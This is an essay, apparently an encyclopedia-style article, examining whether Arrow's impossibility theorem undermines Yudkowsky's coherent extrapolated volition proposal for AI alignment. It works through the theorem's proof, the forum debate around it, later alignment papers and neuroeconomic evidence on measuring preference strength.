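# Arrow's impossibility theorem as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition

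## Extrapolated volition and Arrow's theorem

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, for what a superintelligent AI should try to do. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown further together, and it would act on the wishes they would then share. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from economics that Kenneth Arrow published in book form in 1951, states that no method of combining several people's rankings into one group ranking can meet a short list of conditions, each of which looks reasonable by itself. Because CEV has to combine the wishes of billions of people, some writers on rationalist forums argued between about 2008 and 2015 that Arrow's theorem shows CEV is impossible.

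Whether they were right depends on details on both sides: what Yudkowsky wanted the machine to combine, and exactly what Arrow ruled out.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces extrapolated volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. A helper who knows where the diamond is and still hands over box A has followed Fred's request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *decision* for what Fred picks and *volition* for what he would have picked had he known where the diamond was.

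Beyond the easy case of one missing fact, Yudkowsky wants the machine to imagine people who know more, think faster, are more the people they wish they were, and have grown up farther together. Another story about Fred illustrates the wish to be a better person. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The machine's model of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, that he also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that this belief would deepen over the years. With less hatred in him, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people change one another's minds, and a machine that extrapolated each person in isolation would miss this.

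The result for each person is a set of *extrapolated preferences*, the preferences that person would have after all this learning and reflection. Yudkowsky does not expect these to be clear and consistent. He uses "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could go several ways and "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself. Arrow's theorem applies to the next step, combining different people's preferences, so we can assume here that the machine already has a clear and consistent set for each living person.

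It then looks for wishes that people share. Yudkowsky's wording matters because the objection from Arrow depends on what kind of information the machine may use. "Coherence is not a simple question of a majority vote," he writes. It should reflect how strongly people want things as well as how many of them do. In his example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He writes that "the variables are quantitative, not qualitative." Coherence increases when more people actively agree, and when they hold their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases when people actively disagree, though less so if the opponents are muddled.

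The same idea appears in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference site about AI alignment. In its example, most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small minority that strongly opposed this should be able to prevent it.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives no formula for this, with no unit for the strength of a wish and no rate for trading strength against the number of people who share it. He also takes part of the account back by the end of the paper, where he treats CEV as only a first step, a way of asking humanity what code it would like to run next. He reclassifies his rules about coherence as features of a nice place to live, which may or may not belong in that first step. The passage about strength is therefore good evidence of what he had in mind, but poor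 evidence that he had worked out a rule. He also wants the machine to hold back where wishes conflict, so it doesn't have to settle every question.

### Rankings, utilities and profiles

Economists describe what a person wants in two main ways. *Ordinal preferences* show only which of two options the person likes better. *Cardinal utilities* are numbers whose differences are also meaningful, so they can show that, for a single person, the step from C up to B matters more than the step from B up to A.

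A standard method, developed in the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, derives such numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose Ann likes future A best, future C worst, and future B in between. She can choose either B for certain or a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when it is close to 0 she takes B. At some value in between, she does not care which she gets. If that value is 0.6, then B has utility 0.6 on a scale where A has 1 and C has 0, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If Ann's choices among gambles meet certain consistency requirements, one set of numbers accounts for all of them, and she always takes the gamble with the higher average utility. These numbers are her *von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*.

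The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply Ann's numbers by ten and add five, they become 15, 11 and 5, which predict the same choices. In general, *u* and *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, represent the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this "scaling and shifting". The ratios between gaps stay the same, so Ann's step from C to B is one and a half times her step from B to A on either scale.

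The freedom to choose a zero and a unit is harmless for one person but causes trouble when there are two. Ann's and Ben's numbers each have their own zero and unit, and their choices between gambles don't determine whether one of his units is worth one of hers. Saying that Ann gains more than Ben is an *interpersonal comparison*, which requires a common scale.

A *profile* lists the preferences of each person in the group. An *aggregation rule* is a mathematical function that turns each profile into a single ranking for the group. The same profile always gets the same ranking, so drawing lots does not count as a rule.

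In Arrow's framework, a profile contains only rankings. He did not deny that some preferences may be stronger than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he saw no point in including the strength of preferences because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so a rule could do nothing meaningful with that information.

Arrow's theorem assumes that each person's ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Real people's preferences are sometimes intransitive. Arbital gives the example of someone who would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions.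 One suggestion there is to work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. Extrapolation might remove many such cycles, but Arrow's theorem already assumes there are none, so any problem in the group's ranking has to come from combining the individual rankings.

### Three people and three futures

Suppose the machine already has the extrapolated preferences of three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, and could bring about any of three futures, A, B and C.

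| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | B, C, A |
| Cal | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | C, A, B |

Each person's best future has the value 1 and their worst has 0. This scale is a convention, and it does not mean that Ann's best future is worth as much to her as Ben's is to him.

Now suppose the three vote on the futures two at a time. A beats B with the votes of Ann and Cal, B beats C with those of Ann and Ben, and C beats A with those of Ben and Cal, each by two to one. This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever future the machine picks, two of the three people both prefer the same alternative.

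Three people with strict rankings of three options can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and 12 of those, a little under 6%, produce a cycle. The share grows with the number of people and options. Large electorates would often run into cycles if every profile were equally likely, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. No one knows how often they would occur among extrapolated humans. Arrow's theorem does not depend on that frequency, because it concerns how a rule behaves across all profiles.

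The rankings leave out a good deal of what the utilities contain. In each of the three votes the winning side has two people and the losing side has one, and the gaps look like this, each on the person's own scale:

| Vote | Winning side | Losing side |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Ann 0.4, Cal 0.2 | Ben 1 |
| B over C | Ann 0.6, Ben 0.1 | Cal 1 |
| C over A | Ben 0.9, Cal 0.8 | Ann 1 |

In each vote, the person who loses is choosing between their best future and their worst. The first vote looks rather like Yudkowsky's case of the 60% and the 10%, in that two people with fairly mild preferences outvote one whose preference is as strong as his scale allows. A rule that uses only rankings cannot take account of how strong these preferences are. If Ben's utility for C dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, he would feel very differently about the three futures, but his ranking would still be B, C, A, so every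 rule of Arrow's kind would have to return the same answer. Weighing Ben's 1 against Ann's 0.4 is an interpersonal comparison, and whether that is legitimate is a separate question.

### The theorem

Condorcet had found a fault in one method. Arrow, who was still a graduate student, asked which methods of any kind could satisfy certain requirements. In the form that is now standard, his answer is as follows. Suppose that a group has finitely many members, at least two, and that there are at least three options. Then no aggregation rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

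- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule yields a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- *Ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- *The Pareto condition*: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* strictly above *y*.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if every person ranks *x* against *y* in the same way in two profiles, then the group ranks *x* against *y* in the same way in both.
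- *No dictator*: there is no person such that, in every profile and for every pair of options, the group strictly prefers whatever that person strictly prefers.

Unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle every combination of preferences over a fixed set of options. Three options allow 13 rankings, counting ties, so a rule for Ann, Ben and Cal must handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow required this because people choose a rule before they know what the preferences will be. The programmers of a CEV would be in the same position, since they would have to write the procedure before knowing what extrapolated people want.

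To illustrate independence, suppose all three people change their minds about B. Ann now ranks B, A, C; Ben ranks C, A, B; and Cal ranks B, C, A. Ann still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. Independence therefore requires the group's ranking of A against C to stay the same, however their rankings of B have changed.

Majority voting meets all of these conditions except ordering. It handles any profile, respects unanimity, compares two options at a time and has no dictator, but it sometimes produces a cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) presents the theorem as extending this result beyond majority voting: any rule that meets the other four conditions produces a cycle in at least one profile.

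### The proof by decisive groups

The proof below mostly follows *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Goldman 1998), a course note that reproduces the economist Amartya Sen's version. It uses two definitions. A set of people is *decisive* for *x* over *y* if the rule ranks *x* above *y* whenever all of them prefer *x* to *y*, whatever anyone else prefers. The set is *almost decisive* for *x* over *y* if the rule ranks *x* above *y* whenever all of them prefer *x* to *y* and everyone else prefers *y* to *x*.

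Winning when all outsiders are opposed is logically weaker than winning whatever the outsiders prefer, though it sounds harder, because it covers only one pattern of opinion among them. A perverse rule might let some people win against everyone else but lose once a few outsiders agreed with them. Step 2 excludes that. Below, "overall" refers to the group's ranking.

1. **All the people together are decisive over every pair.** This is the Pareto condition in other words.

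2. **People who are almost decisive over one pair are decisive over every pair.** Let G be a group that is almost decisive for A over B. Take a profile in which the members of G rank A, B, C, while everyone else puts B on top and ranks A and C in any way they like. Unrestricted domain obliges the rule to deal with it. A comes above B overall, because G is almost decisive there and all outsiders prefer B. B comes above C by Pareto, because everyone prefers B to C. By transitivity A comes above C. The outsiders were free to rank A and C as they pleased, and by independence the views about B cannot affect how A and C stand. So G is decisive for A over C.

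A similar profile replaces the winning option instead of the losing one. The members of G rank C first, A second and B third, and everyone else ranks A last. C comes above A by Pareto and A comes above B because of G, so C comes above B, and G is also decisive for C over B. These two moves cover all the remaining pairs. A over C leads to B over C, and then to B over A. C over B leads to C over A. A over C also leads back to A over B, for which G is now fully decisive. The same moves cover any further options.

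3. **A decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.** Begin with all three people, and let Ben share Ann's ranking for the moment. Ann and Ben rank A, B, C, and Cal ranks C, A, B. Everyone prefers A to B, so A comes above B overall. If C also comes above B, then Cal has won that pair alone against the other two. By independence he wins it whenever he stands alone in this way, so he is almost decisive for C over B, and step 2 makes him decisive over everything. If C does not come above B, then by completeness B is at least as high as C. A is above B, so by transitivity A is above C. Only Ann and Ben wanted that, so by the same reasoning the two of them are decisive.

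Suppose the decisive pair is Ann and Ben, and Ben returns to his own ranking of B, C, A, which restores the profile with the majority cycle. Ann and Ben both prefer B to C, so B ranks above C overall. If A ranks above C, Ann has prevailed alone against Ben and Cal, so she is decisive. If it does not, C ranks at least as high as A, and since B is above C, B is also above A. Only Ben prefers B to A, so in that case he is decisive.

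4. **Repeating step 3 leaves one person.** In a larger population, split the decisive group into two parts, give one part Ann's ranking and the other Ben's, and let anybody outside the group have Cal's. One of the two parts turns out to be decisive. Since the number of people is finite, the splitting ends with a single person who is decisive over every pair. That person is a dictator, which contradicts the last condition.

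The argument works even for a population as large as humanity. If each round splits the decisive group in half, 33 rounds are enough to get from eight billion people to one. The rankings in step 3 are those of Condorcet's example, and the lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011) also use them to shrink a decisive group. Majority voting avoids a dictator only because it gives no transitive ranking in this case.

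*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) reaches the same conclusion with a more abstract argument. The decisive groups under a rule of this kind form an ultrafilter, a collection of sets that behave as "large" sets should. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, and any two large sets have a large overlap. On a finite population, every ultrafilter includes a set with one member. On an infinite population it may not, which is why the theorem needs the word "finitely".

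A defense of CEV against Arrow's theorem has to show that one of these steps fails. The table lists where the argument uses each assumption and gives a rule that becomes possible without it. Most of the examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice.

| Assumption | Where the proof needs it | A rule that is possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| At least three options | Step 2, for the third option | A majority vote between two options |
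| Finitely many people | Step 4 | Following the "large" sets in an infinite population |
| Unrestricted domain | Steps 2 and 3, for every invented profile | Majority voting among an odd number of people whose views line up along one dimension |
| Ordering | Steps 2 and 3 | Majority voting, cycles included |
| Pareto condition | Steps 1, 2 and 3 | One unchanging ranking, whatever people want |
| Independence | Steps 2 and 3, to carry a result from one profile to others | The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking |
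| No dictator | The contradiction in step 4 | Copying Ann's ranking |

Rejecting some of these assumptions would not help a defender of CEV. Humanity is finite, the machine will have more than two futures to consider, and nobody wants it to follow one person's preferences alone or to ignore everyone's. The assumptions a defender might reasonably reject are unrestricted domain, ordering and independence.

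Ordering can also be partly relaxed. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that the spreading of decisiveness in step 2 needs only quasi-transitivity, which requires strict preferences to be transitive but not ties. The shrinking in step 3 needs full transitivity because, in its last move, C might only tie with A, and the argument must still show that B ranks strictly above A.

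The definition of a profile contains one more assumption, that the rule receives only rankings. When Ann wins alone on A against C in step 3, independence extends this result to every profile in which she prefers A to C and the others do not. These include cases where she cares a great deal and the others hardly at all, and cases where the reverse is true. A rule that could respond to the numbers in the first table might have reason to treat these cases differently, so the inference would not go through as it stands. Yudkowsky's remark about quantitative variables is relevant to this part of the proof.

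### Two common misreadings

Arrow's theorem applies even when everyone's preferences are reported truthfully. The rankings in the proof are people's true ones, and the contradiction still arises. Many people who meet the theorem in discussions of elections think it is about strategic voting, where voters misreport their preferences to get a better result. CEV would avoid that problem because it works from a model of each mind rather than from submitted rankings, but this doesn't exempt it from Arrow's theorem.

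The result about strategic voting is separate from Arrow's theorem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently of each other in the 1970s, and it concerns rules that pick a single winner. If at least three options can win and the rule accepts all profiles, then either one person always gets the best available result or, in some profile, somebody does better by misreporting their preferences. Strategic voting played no part in Arrow's own presentation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem notes. Others have since used it to defend the independence condition, arguing that rules without it invite manipulation. This reason for accepting the condition may well be weaker where there are no ballots, but that doesn't affect the theorem itself.

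The other misreading concerns the dictator. A dictator in Arrow's sense is a single person who prevails in every profile, including those in which everyone else wants the opposite. Suppose Ben came round to Cal's ranking, so that both had C, A, B. Majority voting would then rank the futures C, A, B, and Cal would get his way on every pair. He still would not be a dictator, because if Ann and Ben both ranked B, C, A instead, he would lose to them on B against C. Casting the deciding vote when the other two are split doesn't make him a dictator either. Arrow proved that there is someone who gets their way in every profile, which is a stronger claim than that every profile has someone who gets their way.

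Even a dictator in Arrow's sense can be harmless when the range of profiles is narrow. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always make up two of the three votes. He therefore always wins and fits the definition of a dictator, although he only follows his neighbour. The example works only because Zelig is never alone in his preferences. Unrestricted domain also includes profiles in which one person disagrees with everyone else, and a dictator wins in those too. If Ann were the dictator, her slight preference for A over B would decide the outcome even if everyone else strongly preferred B.

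## Restating the forum objection as premises

The people who raised Arrow's theorem against CEV did so in short forum posts and comments that left several steps of the argument unstated. Two posts on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, matter most. Luke Muehlhauser wrote one in September 2011 to answer the objection, and an anonymous author wrote the other in March 2013 to argue for it.

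### Arrow on the mailing lists

The dispute is older than CEV. In April 2000, the Extropians mailing list, whose members were interested in how technology might transform human life, discussed an interview with the computer scientist Bill Joy. In *Re: Re: Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, T.0. Morrow (2000) complained that Joy ignored Arrow by writing as if a collective "we" could choose the shape of the world. Morrow gave an example of three voters with the same rankings as Ann, Ben and Cal, and concluded that Arrow had made it hard for reasonable people to claim they could get group preferences out of individual ones.

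Hal Finney (2000) went further in *Re: Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, writing that even "an omniscient, omnipotent being" could not create a world that met the most basic postulates of fairness. His claim is close to the later case against CEV, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Arrow's Social Choice Theorem*, replied within hours that Finney's conclusion might be right but did not follow from Arrow's work. Arrow had required a rule to accept every possible preference ordering. Hanson thought the theorem no longer applied to creatures whose preferences fit expected utility, the theory behind von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers. He also thought that plausible group preferences were, if anything, too easy to define, because there were many of them and most people would disagree with whichever one somebody picked.

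Morrow conceded part of this in a follow-up message that evening. Suppose Able prefers apples to oranges by three units and oranges to bananas by two, while Baker prefers oranges to bananas by five and bananas to apples by two. If their units are the same size, oranges come out best, with a total of 9 against 5 for apples and 2 for bananas. Morrow accepted that Arrow's result would not hold if we could compare degrees of preference in this way, but he denied that we could.

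After Yudkowsky published CEV in 2004, few of its early critics named Arrow. On SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, discussed a different formal question, whether the machine should determine what extrapolated humanity would want or what it would decide. Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that the extrapolation might never settle on one collective volition, because any prediction covers a range of possible futures. His alternative called for "some formula" to combine the happiness of all humans, but he did not ask whether Arrow's theorem would be a problem for the formula. The LessWrong wiki's entry on CEV lists two main problems, the difficulty of programming it and the chance that human values do not converge. It mentions Arrow only in the title of Muehlhauser's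 post, under further reading.

### Muehlhauser's four criteria

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), starts after the machine has extrapolated everyone. He supposes that the simulated people agree about the facts but that their preferences have converged less. He cites Aumann's agreement theorem for the agreement about facts, by which ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. He then lists four "common-sense criteria" for the machine's final utility function.

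| Muehlhauser's criterion | Nearest part of Arrow's theorem | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences dictate what the AI does | No dictator | He adds that several people's preferences must count |
| Determinism: the same choices and utility function always give the same decision | The definition of an aggregation rule | Arrow has no separate condition for it |
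| Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the AI | Pareto condition | None that matters |
| Independence: if the group prefers A to B, a new option C does not change that | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | He describes a new option, Arrow a new profile |
| Not listed | Unrestricted domain | Missing |
| Not listed | Ordering | Implied by asking for a utility function |

The most important omission from Muehlhauser's list is the condition that the procedure must handle every profile of rankings. Without it, his four criteria are consistent, even for a machine that receives only rankings. If the programmers somehow knew that an odd number of extrapolated people would have single-peaked preferences along one dimension, majority voting would meet all four criteria and still give a transitive ranking. Adding the condition makes the criteria contradictory.

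The determinism criterion adds less than it seems to, since Arrow's definition of a rule already excludes lotteries. But it still rules out one way to avoid the theorem, because Arrow's theorem does not cover procedures that use chance, as a commenter on the 2013 post, jacobt, later pointed out.

A Borda count for Ann, Ben and Cal shows how Muehlhauser's version of independence differs from Arrow's. Each person's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0, which gives all three futures 3 points. If Ben then changes his ranking to B, A, C by moving C to the bottom, A rises to 4 points, B stays at 3 and C falls to 2. A now beats B, although nobody has changed their mind about A against B. Arrow's condition forbids this, but Muehlhauser's wording does not clearly cover it, because C was available all along. If we add the assumption that, when only A and B are available, the choice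 may depend only on how people rank those two, then Muehlhauser's condition implies Arrow's, ties aside.

The mistake is old, and Arrow may have made it himself. To motivate the condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the natural way to picture this is that an option disappears while everyone's preferences stay the same, which is not the situation his formal condition describes.

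Muehlhauser did not think the theorem defeated CEV. He thought it applied only if extrapolated preferences were ordinal, and he argued from neuroscience that the brain stores preferences as quantities with a natural unit. Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer on decision theory, doubted in the comments that many people saw Arrow's theorem as the main obstacle to combining preferences.

### The 2013 post

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) names Muehlhauser's post as prerequisite reading but rejects his way of avoiding the problem. Its anonymous author states the theorem as follows: no algorithm for combining ordinal preferences can *necessarily* obey Arrow's four fairness criteria and also produce a transitive ordering. The word "necessarily" restores the condition that Muehlhauser left out, since an algorithm that obeys the criteria only for some profiles does not obey them necessarily. The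 author then argues that cardinal preferences do not help, citing a 1977 theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler.

After ruling that out, the author asks which condition CEV should give up. Giving up transitivity looks too dangerous because somebody could exploit an agent with circular preferences, which the author calls "a clear existential risk". Weakening independence "may be feasible", and the author's quick look at the literature suggests that welfare economists often choose it. The author nevertheless ends the post by proposing Arrow's theorem as "one of the strongest objections against CEV".

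These two judgments are hard to reconcile. If CEV can do without independence, Arrow's theorem still allows it many procedures. The objection is then only that CEV loses something by dropping the condition, and the post does not describe that loss.

### The argument step by step

Neither post sets the argument out in full. A version that uses the theorem correctly looks like this:

1. CEV has to combine the extrapolated preferences of many people, and those preferences still differ.
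2. The procedure receives only each person's ranking of the options.
3. Any profile of rankings may turn up.
4. The procedure has to return a complete and transitive ranking of the options.
5. An acceptable procedure meets the Pareto condition and independence, and it has no dictator.
6. By Arrow's theorem, no procedure can do all of this for a finite group of two or more people with at least three options.

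Therefore CEV has no acceptable procedure.

The conclusion follows, and Arrow proved the sixth step, so a defender of CEV has to deny one of the other five. Each of those denials is a different reply to the objection.

| Premise | Reply | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated preferences still differ | People who knew more and had grown up together would agree on what matters | Yudkowsky hopes for this; Muehlhauser expects it more of beliefs than of preferences |
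| Only rankings go in | Preferences have strengths, and the machine can use them | Hanson and Muehlhauser |
| Any profile may turn up | Extrapolated people could hold only some of the possible preferences | Hanson points to the assumption |
| A complete ranking comes out | The machine can hold back where wishes conflict | Yudkowsky, in the 2004 proposal |
| The fairness conditions are all required | Independence is not worth keeping | *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, as a possibility |

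The premise about disagreement has a different role from the others, because Arrow's theorem holds whether or not the people a rule is eventually used on disagree. But if everyone ended up with the same strict ranking, the Pareto condition would settle every pair, and a defender could reasonably ask why it matters what the rule would have done for a humanity with different preferences. Partial agreement would help the defender less, since Ann, Ben and Cal could agree on a thousand questions and still have a majority cycle over the three futures that remain.

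CEV would run on one population, with one set of extrapolated preferences. This counts against the fifth premise, independence, more than against the third, which requires a rule to handle every possible profile (2,197 of them even for three people and three futures). The economist Ian Little raised a similar objection to Arrow in 1952. If tastes changed, he wrote, we would have "a new world and a new order", and nobody need demand that the new order correspond to the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Amartya Sen and others later took Little to be objecting to the requirement that a rule's results at different profiles match. Independence imposes that requirement, but a rule can accept every profile without meeting it.

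CEV probably has to consider several profiles anyway, because of what Yudkowsky called "spread". If the machine cannot determine whether Ben would end up with the ranking B, C, A or B, A, C, it has to compute what its procedure would return for both.

A defender who denies the third premise needs a reason to think that certain preferences will not occur. In the encyclopedia's example, several people are dividing a pie, and we know that each cares only about the size of their own slice, so the rule doesn't need to handle someone who wants a smaller one. Economists can sometimes assume this kind of self-interest, but it is harder to know in advance what people would prefer after thinking for a thousand years longer than anyone has.

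The fifth premise is a moral claim. Arrow called his conditions value judgments, and he recognized that a rule should not always satisfy them all. In the discussion of the 2013 post, Yudkowsky wrote that theorems of this kind often fail at independence "when you try to do morally sensible-seeming things with them". Anyone who raises the objection therefore has to defend independence for CEV, and neither post includes an attempt to do so.

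### Impossible, imperfect or dangerous

Even with the premises in order, their conclusion is easy to overstate. People who used Arrow's theorem against CEV, or against collective choice in general, moved between three claims: that no procedure exists, that every procedure is imperfect, and that every procedure is dangerous.

Taken literally, the claim that no procedure exists is false. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. These votes contain a majority cycle, and three well-known methods all return a ranking:

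| Method | How it treats these votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | The two larger majorities, C over A and B over C, stand; the smallest, A over B, would complete a cycle and is ignored | B, C, A |

Each method puts a different option first. Hanson described this difficulty in 2000. There are too many plausible answers, and nothing in the rankings determines which to choose. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to write the code for CEV, but it is nearly the opposite of having no procedure.

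Arrow's theorem does imply that every procedure is imperfect, provided that "imperfect" means failing at least one of Arrow's conditions and that the machine receives only rankings. This restates the theorem, and it applies equally to every parliament and committee. How much it matters depends on which condition fails and how often. A dictatorship is far worse than majority voting, which fails only when majority preferences form a cycle, even though each fails just one of the five conditions.

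The claim that every procedure is dangerous needs another premise, which the 2013 post's author supplied in the comments. Yudkowsky had asked what would go wrong if the machine simply added people's utility functions, and why he should care. The author answered that human values are fragile and that "an imperfect aggregation procedure for CEV will shatter those values".

On LessWrong, "fragile" referred to Yudkowsky's argument that human values have many parts, and that a powerful machine whose goal left out just one of them might produce a future worth almost nothing. In one of his examples, a machine that had learned every part of human values except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

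A failure of independence would not have this effect. Suppose that everyone's extrapolated preferences include a dislike of endless repetition, so that everyone prefers some varied future to the repetitive one. The Borda count satisfies the Pareto condition, so it ranks the varied future higher, and the repetitive one cannot come first. Its failure of independence affects how it settles conflicts, such as the one between Ann, Ben and Cal. Values that only some people hold may lose out in these conflicts, which could be bad for those people, but no procedure can fulfill wishes that are incompatible. If the machine had left boredom out when it extrapolated each person, even a procedure that met all of Arrow's conditions could not put it back. Fragility is a reason to worry about what goes into the procedure, which Arrow's theorem does not address.

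The commenter jacobt made the general point more briefly, writing that a procedure can violate Arrow's criteria without causing an existential catastrophe. His example was a worldwide election by range voting, in which people give each option a score. He wrote that this would not be the best way to decide everything, but most likely wouldn't be an existential risk either. Jacobt was answering the post's remark about transitivity, though his point also applies to the claim about fragile values. It is enough to refute the inference that an imperfect procedure must be catastrophic. It is less reassuring about CEV, because voters can reverse a bad decision at the next election, while a superintelligence that acts on a flawed ranking may leave nobody able to correct it.

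The mechanism behind the remark about transitivity is usually called a money pump. Suppose the machine follows the majority among Ann, Ben and Cal, and starts with future C. Ann and Ben prefer B to C, so it gives up a small amount of some resource to exchange C for B. Ann and Cal prefer A to B, so it gives up a little more to get A. Ben and Cal prefer C to A, so it gives up more again to return to C. Repeated often enough, this could waste a great deal. But somebody has to keep offering the exchanges, and a machine that remembered the last round could refuse them. The danger comes from acting on each majority separately, and a designer who knew about the cycle would have no reason to build a machine that does that.

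### Later uses of the objection

The objection did not become the standard case against CEV. In February 2015 Katja Grace included Muehlhauser's post, which claimed to have answered Arrow, among the links for the CEV session of an online reading group she was leading on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Papers on AI alignment have since discussed Arrow's theorem, mostly without CEV. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, mentions it only to set it aside, because it rests on constraints that "may not apply to AI systems". One of the two he names, the need to give voters an incentive to be honest, is not among Arrow's conditions. His own case depends on theorems about comparing populations. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, nevertheless cites him for "social-choice impossibility results" without mentioning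 that he set Arrow's theorem aside. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) includes the claim that Arrow's theorem can show that no AI system treats all its users and supervisors equally. That conclusion needs Arrow's other conditions too, since the Borda count treats all voters equally. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, similarly concludes that no unique voting rule would let developers train models on human feedback while treating everyone who gives it equally. Others draw more modest conclusions. Conitzer and colleagues treat the theorem as the start of a literature on which conditions to weaken. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two language models negotiate over hospital triage, and write that deliberation "navigates rather than resolves" the constraint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) addresses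 CEV directly, and its objection is that CEV requires somebody to solve the whole problem of extrapolation.

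## Checking for a natural unit of preference in the brain

Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, argued that Arrow's theorem wouldn't apply because the AI would receive more than rankings. Many economists since Vilfredo Pareto had held that utility has no natural unit, because a person's choices don't reveal one. Muehlhauser answered that neuroscience had found one. He claimed that the brain encodes preferences as quantities measured in "action potentials per second", the rate at which nerve cells fire brief electrical pulses. He thought these quantities would let an AI have a utility function that met all four of his criteria.

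A firing rate would give the machine more information than von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities do, because a count of pulses has no arbitrary zero or unit. Forty pulses per second is twice twenty in both Ann's brain and Ben's. If the rate measured how much a person wants something, the machine could put everybody on one scale just by measuring firing rates.

Neurons' firing rates could serve as a natural unit of preference only if they encode how much a person values an option, and not only which option comes first. That value must also be the kind that CEV should count, and equal firing rates in two people must mean equal value.

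### Do neurons encode value by degree?

Muehlhauser had pointed to an earlier post, but several commenters could not find support for the claim there. One of them traced it to two pages of a textbook by Paul Glimcher, a leading researcher in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (Wu and Glimcher, 2018) describes the theory. Certain nerve cells fire faster for options that a person or animal values more, and neuroeconomists call the average rate *subjective value*. One network, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex at the front of the brain, learns and stores these values. Another, which includes part of the parietal cortex further back, compares the options, and the person or animal chooses the one with the highest rate. Rates range from zero to about a thousand pulses per second. They also vary at random from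 moment to moment, which helps to explain why people sometimes pick the option they like slightly less.

Single-cell recordings support the idea that value comes in degrees. In *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* (2024), 46 of 122 neurons in a frontal area tracked the value of an offer, and the average firing rate rose almost steadily as the value increased. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* describes a neural version of the test that gave Ann's future B a utility of 0.6. The researchers looked for the probability at which a cell responded identically to a gamble and a safe option.

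But more pulses do not always mean more value. In *Reactivation of associative structure specific outcome responses during prospective evaluation* (2017), 15 of 125 orbitofrontal neurons responded to the size of an offer described visually to the animal. Eight fired faster for larger offers and seven fired more slowly. A machine that measured value by counting pulses would therefore need to identify which cells to include and whether each fires faster or more slowly as value rises.

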